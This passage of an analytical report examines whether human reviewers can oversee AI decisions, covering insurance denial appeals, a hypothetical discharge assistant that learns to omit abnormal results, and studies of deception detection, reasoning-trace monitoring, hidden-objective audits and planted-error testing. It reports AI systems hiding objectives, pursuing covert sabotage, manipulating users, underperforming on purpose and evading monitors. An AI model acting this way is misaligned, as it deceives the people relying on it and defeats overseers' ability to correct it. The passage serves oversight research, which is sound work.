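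A decision can also produce the outcome that seems to confirm it. The Polish system placed about 30 per cent of unemployed people in the group for whom job centres could do little. If they were still out of work a year later, the classification might have been correct, or they might have stayed unemployed because nobody helped them.

Appeals are some of the best evidence about insurance refusals, because someone looks at the case again. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers 19 private insurers that provide Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. In June 2024 they refused 12 per cent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of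 these refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered. The reversal rate was 97 per cent for refusals issued by naviHealth, which handled half of the requests.

Out of 10,000 requests, these rates imply 1,200 refusals, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 984 refusals again. The share of mistakes among them may be lower than the 95 per cent reversed on appeal, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case, and an appeal may include documents that the first reviewer lacked. But even if only a third were mistaken, about 328 mistakes would remain uncorrected, more than the total number of reversals. HHS OIG concludes that some people were initially refused care they needed.

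HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found a reversal rate on appeal of only 36 per cent for refusals of long-term hospital care. The higher rate for nursing-facility requests suggests that their initial reviews were unusually poor, but does not explain why. These figures concern admission, whereas nH Predict estimates the length of care, so they do not test that tool. They were also published two years after the decisions, too late to help reviewers learn how far to trust a recommendation.

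The lawsuit alleges that 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, but social media posts have presented this figure as nH Predict's error rate. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. With so few appeals, a 90 per cent reversal rate is compatible with very different overall error rates.

### Green's case for proof before reliance

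In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that legislators have been relying on an ability to oversee algorithms that nobody has demonstrated. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, which draws on his review, lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with such rules.

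Green concludes from existing research that people cannot perform the oversight functions these policies assign to them. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. He proposes moving the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification democratically before the agency could use the algorithm.

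The Cigna and Polish records support Green's diagnosis, but they also show that it doesn't distinguish limited human ability from poor working conditions. The reviewers in these records had seconds to decide or feared their supervisors, and they might have performed better with more time and protection. The experiments on automation bias are better evidence about ability, because they found many errors among people who had time to look.

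*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop", comparing its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. A company may mention a human reviewer to reassure people without explaining what the reviewer sees or can change. The paper is conceptual and leaves it to future research to survey how often practitioners override AI. It cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations did worse when the AI was the stronger partner and better when it was not.

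That finding gives reason to doubt that adding a reviewer to a highly accurate system will improve its decisions. It does not show that review is useless, because a human and a system together can do worse than the better of the two alone and still do better than the weaker one. Average accuracy also weights every mistake equally, while a legislator may accept some extra delays to prevent one death.

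Green's proposal also has practical difficulties. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that convincing evidence may require several expensive studies, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is unclear how often an agency should repeat the tests when the software or the staff change. Some goals, such as fairness, have no agreed correct answer against which to score the reviewer. But the article supports Green's underlying concern, warning that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

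Another objection is that Green demands a kind of proof governments rarely require of unaided officials, who also make mistakes. That supports comparing AI-assisted decisions with the ones they replace, but an agency should still check whether its safeguard works. It is also reasonable to place the burden of proof on the agency because it chooses the system and controls the reviewer's workload.

American policy has not adopted Green's sequence. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard, including in the White House's policy framework and new state legislation.

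### What a mandate can achieve without exposing deceit

The best defence of these mandates is that a duty to involve a person gives those affected something definite to enforce, whether or not reviewers are good at detecting misrepresentation. The contract claims against UnitedHealth survived because its policy documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Cigna's requirement of a doctor's evaluation similarly helped the claims against it. These commitments let patients ask whether a doctor made the decision, instead of having to argue about the quality of an algorithm they could not inspect. A court can order the company to produce records that help answer that question.

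Both lawsuits are against the companies rather than the doctors who signed, which partly answers Green's charge that oversight lets institutions escape responsibility. But neither court has yet found an insurer liable, although the UnitedHealth case began in November 2023. So far the mandates have led to litigation and disclosure but no compensation.

Review also makes decisions slower and more expensive, which can protect people even if the reviewer notices nothing. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal normally could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without opening the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A proper review of each claim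 would probably have cost more than refusing it saved. That protection disappeared once reviewers could sign a refusal in about a second. California's SB 1120, which reserves refusals on medical grounds for qualified professionals, could restore it if regulators insist on a real review.

The effort that review requires can work against the person affected. The discharge nurse can approve the assistant's recommendation quickly, but questioning it takes time she may not have.

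A reviewer can also stop gross errors. A nurse who reads only the first line of each summary will notice if a software fault makes the assistant recommend discharge for a patient in intensive care. The Polish clerks, though reluctant, changed about one result in a hundred. Appeals catch other mistakes, especially when the second reviewer is independent and opens the original file, as van Terheyden's did. But someone has to know that a decision is worth appealing, and Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx refusal.

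These benefits justify requiring human review even where the reviewer would never detect deceit, but they depend on someone being able to show that the review was hollow. Suppose a UnitedHealth doctor had spent ten minutes on each case, reading a persuasive report that left out the main reason for further care. The company could truthfully say that a physician had made the decision, and a claim that it had broken its promise would probably fail. Reasoning like that in the European *SCHUFA* judgment would help the claimant only if the doctor almost always followed the report. The Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions, but not the tool's data, rules or source code, which the court considered irrelevant to whether the company had kept its promise.

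## Tests of measures that could help reviewers detect deception

A physician who has already spent ten minutes on a persuasive but incomplete report needs help other than more time. Researchers have tested several aids, including changing the order in which reviewers work, automated lie detectors, help from another AI system and access to a model's reasoning. Hospitals could also test reviewers with planted errors or check the system against other records. Most of the evidence concerns honest mistakes, human lies or deception that researchers arranged, so it is more useful for identifying where each aid fails than for estimating how much it would help on a ward.

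### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A nurse cannot be swayed by the assistant's recommendation if she sees it only after deciding whether a patient can go home. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied an arrangement based on this idea, in which a person and an AI system judge the same case separately. If they agree, the decision stands; otherwise, a second person, who also works without the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

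Berger and colleagues simulated this arrangement rather than running it with live teams. They took ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human judgments on material such as skin lesions, colonoscopies and possibly faked videos, and calculated what every possible pair of people would have decided. In all ten datasets, the arrangement was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

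The whole gain came from the 77 per cent of cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did 11.9 points worse than people with AI advice and 17.2 points worse than people without it. People who had the right answer and then received wrong advice kept their answer 80 per cent of the time, but the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time. Cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so the second person tends to make the same mistake.

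This is a serious weakness against a system whose errors occur in the cases people judge worst, because both people have to be right to stop an error. If each independently judged 90 per cent of easy cases and 50 per cent of hard ones correctly, they would stop 81 per cent of the AI's errors in easy cases and 25 per cent in hard ones. A hospital could instead keep in every patient on whom the nurse and the assistant disagree, which would raise the figures to 90 and 50 per cent but also delay more patients who are well enough to leave.

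Results also depend on how good the second reviewer is. In five datasets that allowed the comparison, pairing someone with a high performer gave results 6 to 17 points better than AI advice did, while pairing them with a low performer gave results 1 to 3 points worse. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers, but this may not help if nobody is good at the task. On hotel reviews, where people could tell fake from genuine only 51 per cent of the time, the arrangement sometimes did worse than AI advice with an explanation.

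To judge the case before seeing the assistant's output, the nurse would have to read the patient's record herself, which is the work the assistant was meant to save her. Hiding the recommendation but still showing her the summary would not help.

### Automated lie detectors

A lie detector gives each statement a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the score above which a statement counts as a lie. To judge a detector without choosing a single threshold, researchers plot its hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen true statement. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

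In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge short accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, half of which contained lies. Participants saw an AI detector's verdict and confidence beside each account. The detector was fictitious, and the researchers set its accuracy at either 89 or 54 per cent. The more accurate version had an AUC of 0.90, but the people who saw its verdicts reached only 0.76. The less accurate version had an AUC of 0.54, and the people who saw its verdicts reached 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

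If the scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, the drop from 0.90 to 0.76 means that sensitivity (d′) falls from about 1.8 to 1.0. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector alone would catch about 57 per cent of lies, while the people it advised would catch only about 26 per cent.

Participants lost accuracy mainly by softening the detector's lie verdicts. When the better detector classified an account as a lie, they moved its score an average of 17 points on a 100-point scale towards "truthful". When it classified an account as true, they moved the score only 3 points the other way. They also moved the score further when the detector was more confident that an account was a lie. This is partly because a very confident verdict sits at the end of the scale, where a cautious person can only move it inwards. But if everyone had moved every score towards the middle of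 the scale by the same proportion, the accounts would have stayed in the same order and the AUC would not have changed, so people must also have overruled the detector on the wrong accounts.

Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people overestimate their ability to spot lies. Those who thought they could outperform the detector departed from it more, though the correlation was modest. The second is that people tend to assume others are honest and know that a false accusation does harm. This second explanation may not apply to a nurse, because she may feel less reluctant to accuse software.

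Her more basic problem is that nobody has shown that a detector this good exists for AI-written summaries. A detector that looks for signs of lying in the text has little to find when every sentence is true. One that examines the model's internal activity might do better, though Wen and colleagues had little success with that approach on the model they trained.

### Help from another AI system

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on a range of tasks, including three sets of transcripts in which an AI assistant had or had not deceived someone. In Hidden Agenda, an assistant posing as a tutor tries to get a person to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, an assistant argues for wrong answers to factual questions. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary office task, such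 as organising emails, while also pursuing a harmful one. People recruited online read the transcripts and marked the assistant's behaviour as suspicious or not.

About two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so someone who answered "suspicious" every time would be right about two thirds of the time, compared with half for a coin toss.

| Dataset | Always answering "suspicious" | People's majority vote | GPT-5-mini |
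|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 64% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | 67% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | 67% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

*Share of transcripts judged correctly. The first column uses the full datasets, and the others use test portions of 60 to 64 transcripts.*

On Hidden Agenda, people beat the model by a single transcript. On SHADE-Arena, both people and the model did worse than someone who never read the transcripts would have. The labels may partly explain this, because the researchers counted a transcript as honest if the agent finished its ordinary task but not the harmful one. An agent that tried to leak a file and failed could appear in the "honest" group, and a reader who called it suspicious would be marked wrong.

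People and the model made different mistakes. In Hidden Agenda, people were better at noticing social manipulation and the model was better at noticing technical threats. This suggests dividing the work so that the model handles most cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. But on these three datasets, the model's confidence was almost useless for predicting whether its answer was correct (AUC about 0.5), so using it to pick cases for human review would have been no better than picking them at random.

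Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on the items where the model was least confident. One showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Across all the tasks, this raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People gained mostly by accepting correct advice, as in the experiments on automation bias.

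The other kind of help split each task into parts and sent people the parts the model was unsure of. This helped with some factual tasks. Xu and colleagues report no gain in detecting deception, but their detailed results show a decline. Of the 17 deception transcripts in this test, people's unaided majority vote was right on nine, and the split version was right on none. The model had divided the conversations by subject, such as questions about gardening, and had never made the assistant's honesty one of the parts.

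A helper for the nurse could fail in the same way. If it broke the discharge summary into claims about temperature, appetite and walking, it would confirm all of them without checking for missing information. With its own access to the laboratory file, it could list the missing results, but an ordinary program could do the same and could not be persuaded to change its output.

### Reading the model's reasoning

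A reasoning trace might contain the potassium result even if the summary does not, but a reader might not notice an omission in the trace itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one trace each, in which a model judged from a picture and a short text whether someone's conduct was acceptable. They had removed an important step from some traces and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others.

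People flagged 69.0 per cent of the traces with contradictions and 66.3 per cent of those with inventions, but only 39.4 per cent of those with omissions. They also flagged 15.5 per cent of the sound traces. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.7 for omissions. A confident tone made people less likely to flag errors but did not increase their trust in the model. When Park and colleagues gave the same task to AI models, the models were also much worse at catching omissions.

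The participants could see the picture and the text, so they could in principle have noticed what was missing. But they were judging moral questions with no agreed answer, where a gap in the argument is harder to establish than a missing laboratory value.

A clearer layout does not necessarily help reviewers find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people compare six ways of presenting a model's reasoning, some with planted errors. Participants preferred the versions organised into plans or sub-problems, but they detected and located errors better in plain step-by-step text. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning, and to high trust with little willingness to check. A hospital that chose its display by asking nurses which one they preferred might therefore choose one that makes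 errors harder to find.

Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning traces repetitive and overwhelming, and relied on web searches and their own knowledge to check the steps. If the nurse has three minutes for a patient, she would do better to read the laboratory file than several pages of the assistant's reasoning.

The trace may also leave out what mattered. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted into the traces of three models reliably changed their answers, which is evidence that traces influence what a model concludes. But when asked to explain the changed answers, the models did not mention the inserted reasoning in over 90 per cent of the cases with the most extreme hints. A nurse who asked the assistant why it recommended discharge could get an equally incomplete account.

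Developers themselves rely on automated monitors to read traces, and this monitoring is becoming harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes complete sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in innocent-looking text.

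OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. But a system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra's traces also contained less incriminating information than earlier models' traces in the company's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease "substantial".

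Later models' reasoning may be even harder to read. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same network layers repeatedly, which allows more computation between written words. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. A hospital that based its oversight on reasoning traces could lose that safeguard after a software update.

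### Auditing the model for hidden objectives

Auditors can investigate what training has taught a model to pursue, rather than judging its outputs one at a time. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, including things users would not want, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's training data and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

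The objective resembles the discharge assistant's habit because both come from pleasing a grader. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think specialists could detect the habit, but less reason to think the hospital could, because its position resembles that of the fourth team. Even the assistant's provider may be in that position if it built on another company's model. The nurse has even less access because she cannot choose what the assistant summarises.

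Auditors who can find a planted objective may still miss one that nobody intended. Marks and colleagues gave their model a definite goal that left traces in its training data. An assistant that has merely become less likely to mention bad results may have nothing so distinct for auditors to find. An audit would also miss a habit that the assistant learned afterwards. OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that the field still needs auditing techniques that do not depend on the reasoning trace.

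### Planted cases

Airports test their security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener reacts. A hospital could test its reviewers in a similar way by taking a sound summary, deleting an abnormal result and changing the recommendation to discharge. The hospital would have to intercept any approval before the patient left.

Planted cases let the nurse learn at once what she missed, whereas she learns the outcomes of real cases late or never. They also make misleading summaries less rare. If 1 per cent of real summaries are misleading and the hospital adds two planted ones for every hundred, she will see about three times as many. The increase may counteract the reluctance to object that Caruso and colleagues found when targets are scarce. No study described here has tested this on people who review AI recommendations.

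A nurse who catches 30 of 50 planted errors has a measured hit rate of 60 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. The hospital could copy omissions found in earlier audits to make the planted errors as hard to spot as the assistant's own. It must then keep the nurse's approvals of planted cases out of the assistant's training data, because training on them would reward the assistant for making the same omissions.

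*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* proposes using a wider version of this to test whether oversight meets the law. Investigators would watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detected faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and correctly overrode bad decisions. They could also compare designs, such as two kinds of explanation or two shift lengths, to see which worked better. Because such studies are expensive, the article suggests that authorities might begin with a checklist and order an experiment only if the answers were unclear.

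That compromise can miss misleading systems. The discharge assistant would do well on a checklist, so an authority that required an experiment only after an unclear checklist result would never require one for it. It would be better to require an experiment whenever a provider has trained a system on its reviewers' approvals. The authority should also set the pass mark before the test, so that nobody can justify a poor result afterwards.

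### Random audits against independent records

Planted cases show how well the reviewer detects misleading summaries, but they don't show how often the assistant misleads her. To estimate that, the hospital has to compare a random sample of real summaries with the laboratory file. A sample of about 300 would usually reveal at least one error if 1 per cent of summaries contained errors, as calculated earlier.

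The two measures are more informative together. Suppose an audit finds that 1 per cent of summaries omit a dangerous result, and planted cases show that nurses catch 40 per cent of such omissions. In 10,000 summaries, about 60 dangerous omissions would then get through. This estimate requires both measures and could not be made from the approval log alone. It also assumes that the planted omissions were as hard to spot as the real ones.

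No published trial appears to have tested random audits against an AI system that misleads its reviewers, so the case for them rests on arithmetic and on experience in other fields. Some limits are clear even without a trial. An auditor can only compare the summary with the record, so she will miss a symptom that the patient mentioned but nobody wrote down. She also needs the record as it stood when the assistant wrote the summary, because leaving out a potassium result that the laboratory reported an hour later is not deception.

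### Limits set before the system acts

Most of these measures assume there is a separate output to review. An agent that handles dozens of tasks an hour leaves no pause for review, and having a person approve every step would remove the reason for using it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose moving much of the human work to before and after the agent acts. The person responsible first sets out rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back. Afterwards, she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the rules.

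Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a researcher's correspondence. She cannot read every reply it sends, but she can decide in advance that it must never discuss unpublished work and must pass all journalists' enquiries to her. The proposal is philosophical, and nobody has yet tested whether it prevents harm. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the person may write the wrong rules, the system may translate them badly or not comply, and the later inspection may miss the problem.

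A misleading system could exploit the last two. If the hospital required a doctor to see any patient with a potassium level above 6.0, but left the assistant to apply the rule, the assistant could fail to report a high reading. The inspector would then be reading the assistant's own justification as part of the record. If a separate program took the value straight from the laboratory's computer and blocked the discharge, the omission would no longer matter. This works only for dangers that someone has anticipated and can write as a rule, but a hospital already knows many of those.

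### Which measures the law requires

| Measure | Article 14 of the AI Act | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Person judges first | Permits it, but sets no order of work | SB 1120 requires a professional's decision but sets no order |
| Second reviewer | Requires two people for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | – |
| Lie detector or AI helper | Permits both, but mentions neither | – |
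| Reasoning traces | Permits their use as an interpretation tool | The Code of Practice lists readable traces as an aid to evaluating models with systemic risk |
| Audit for hidden objectives | Silent | Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks and test; the Code requires evaluations of models with systemic risk |
| Planted cases | Silent | – |
| Random audits | Silent | Article 26 requires monitoring and the keeping of logs; SB 1120 requires periodic review of performance |
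| Limits set in advance | Permits them as a built-in measure | – |

Of the measures in the table, Article 14 explicitly requires only a second reviewer, and only for one use. For that use, two people must verify the match separately, but the text does not say that they must do so before seeing the system's answer. The logging duty is also limited. A hospital has to keep logs for only six months, so one that audits its assistant once a year could already have deleted half of that year's logs.

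Although the Act does not mention such measures, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions for use. If these required a nurse to read the laboratory file before opening the summary, or the hospital to audit 300 random cases each quarter, those measures would become legal duties. Providers have little commercial reason to write such instructions, since an assistant that saves no reading time is hard to sell. An authority could still require them under the broad reading of Article 14 for a system trained on its reviewers' approvals.
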